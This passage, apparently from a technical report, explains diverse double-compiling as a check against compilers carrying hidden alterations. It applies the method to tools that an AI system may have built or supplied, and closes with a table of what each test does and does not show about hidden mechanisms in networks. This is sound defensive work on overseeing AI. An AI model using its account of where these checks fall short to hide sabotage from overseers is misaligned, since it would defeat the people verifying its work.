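Two compilers normally produce different machine code from the same source even when neither has been tampered with, so a difference between a suspect compiler's output and a second compiler's does not show tampering. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gets around this by compiling twice. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler A comes with source code S, and its supplier claims to have produced A by compiling S with an earlier copy of A. The tester also needs a trusted compiler T.

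1. Compile S with T. The result, B, should behave as S specifies, though its machine code will differ from A's because T produced it.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If A has no hidden alterations, A and B are two versions of the same compiler. They behave identically, so they translate S into identical machine code, and C matches A. If A contains a hidden alteration that is not in S, B doesn't have it, because T doesn't insert it. C doesn't have it either, so the comparison fails.

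Wheeler proves formally that, under certain assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source code. T must compile S correctly and must not contain the same alteration, but it can be slow or produce inefficient code. Compiling must also be deterministic, because a time stamp in the output, for example, would make the results differ even without an alteration. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate alteration.

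The assumption about T resembles the independence assumption in differential testing but is weaker, because T has to be right about only one program, while two verifiers must share no faults on any claim that matters. The choice of T still matters. In the message *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!*, Wheeler (2020) welcomed a rebuild of the GNU Mes C compiler as an example of his method but warned that the compilers involved weren't as diverse as one might like.

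A match shows only that the machine code implements the source code. If the builder put a trigger in the source code itself, C and A will both contain it and still match. Diverse double-compiling therefore makes code review more trustworthy but cannot replace it.

For most interpretability tools, the recipient can avoid the problem by running the builder's source code with compilers and libraries from other sources. Double-compiling becomes useful when the AI system that built the tool, or someone who cooperates with it, also supplied the compiler. Double-compiling has no counterpart for trained parts, because retraining on the same data generally doesn't reproduce the weights bit for bit.

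### Claims that each kind of pass supports

The table assumes that the recipient chose the tests after delivery and kept them from the builder.

| Test passed | Claim supported | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Several tools agree on the same inputs | Faults that affect only one of the tools are rare on inputs like these | The answer they agree on is correct, since they may share a fault or someone may have built an input that deceives them all, as in the Lean case |
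| The report stays the same, or changes as predicted, after rewrites | For the networks tested, the report seldom depends on the choices that those rewrites alter | The report describes how the network works |
| The report follows known edits | The tool responds correctly to edits of this kind and size | The tool is right about the parts that nobody edited, or about mechanisms that arose in training |
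| The tool finds withheld planted cases and reports none in clean networks | The tool misses few cases planted in this way (fewer than about 5% after 59 finds out of 59) | A network is free of hidden mechanisms because the tool found none in it |
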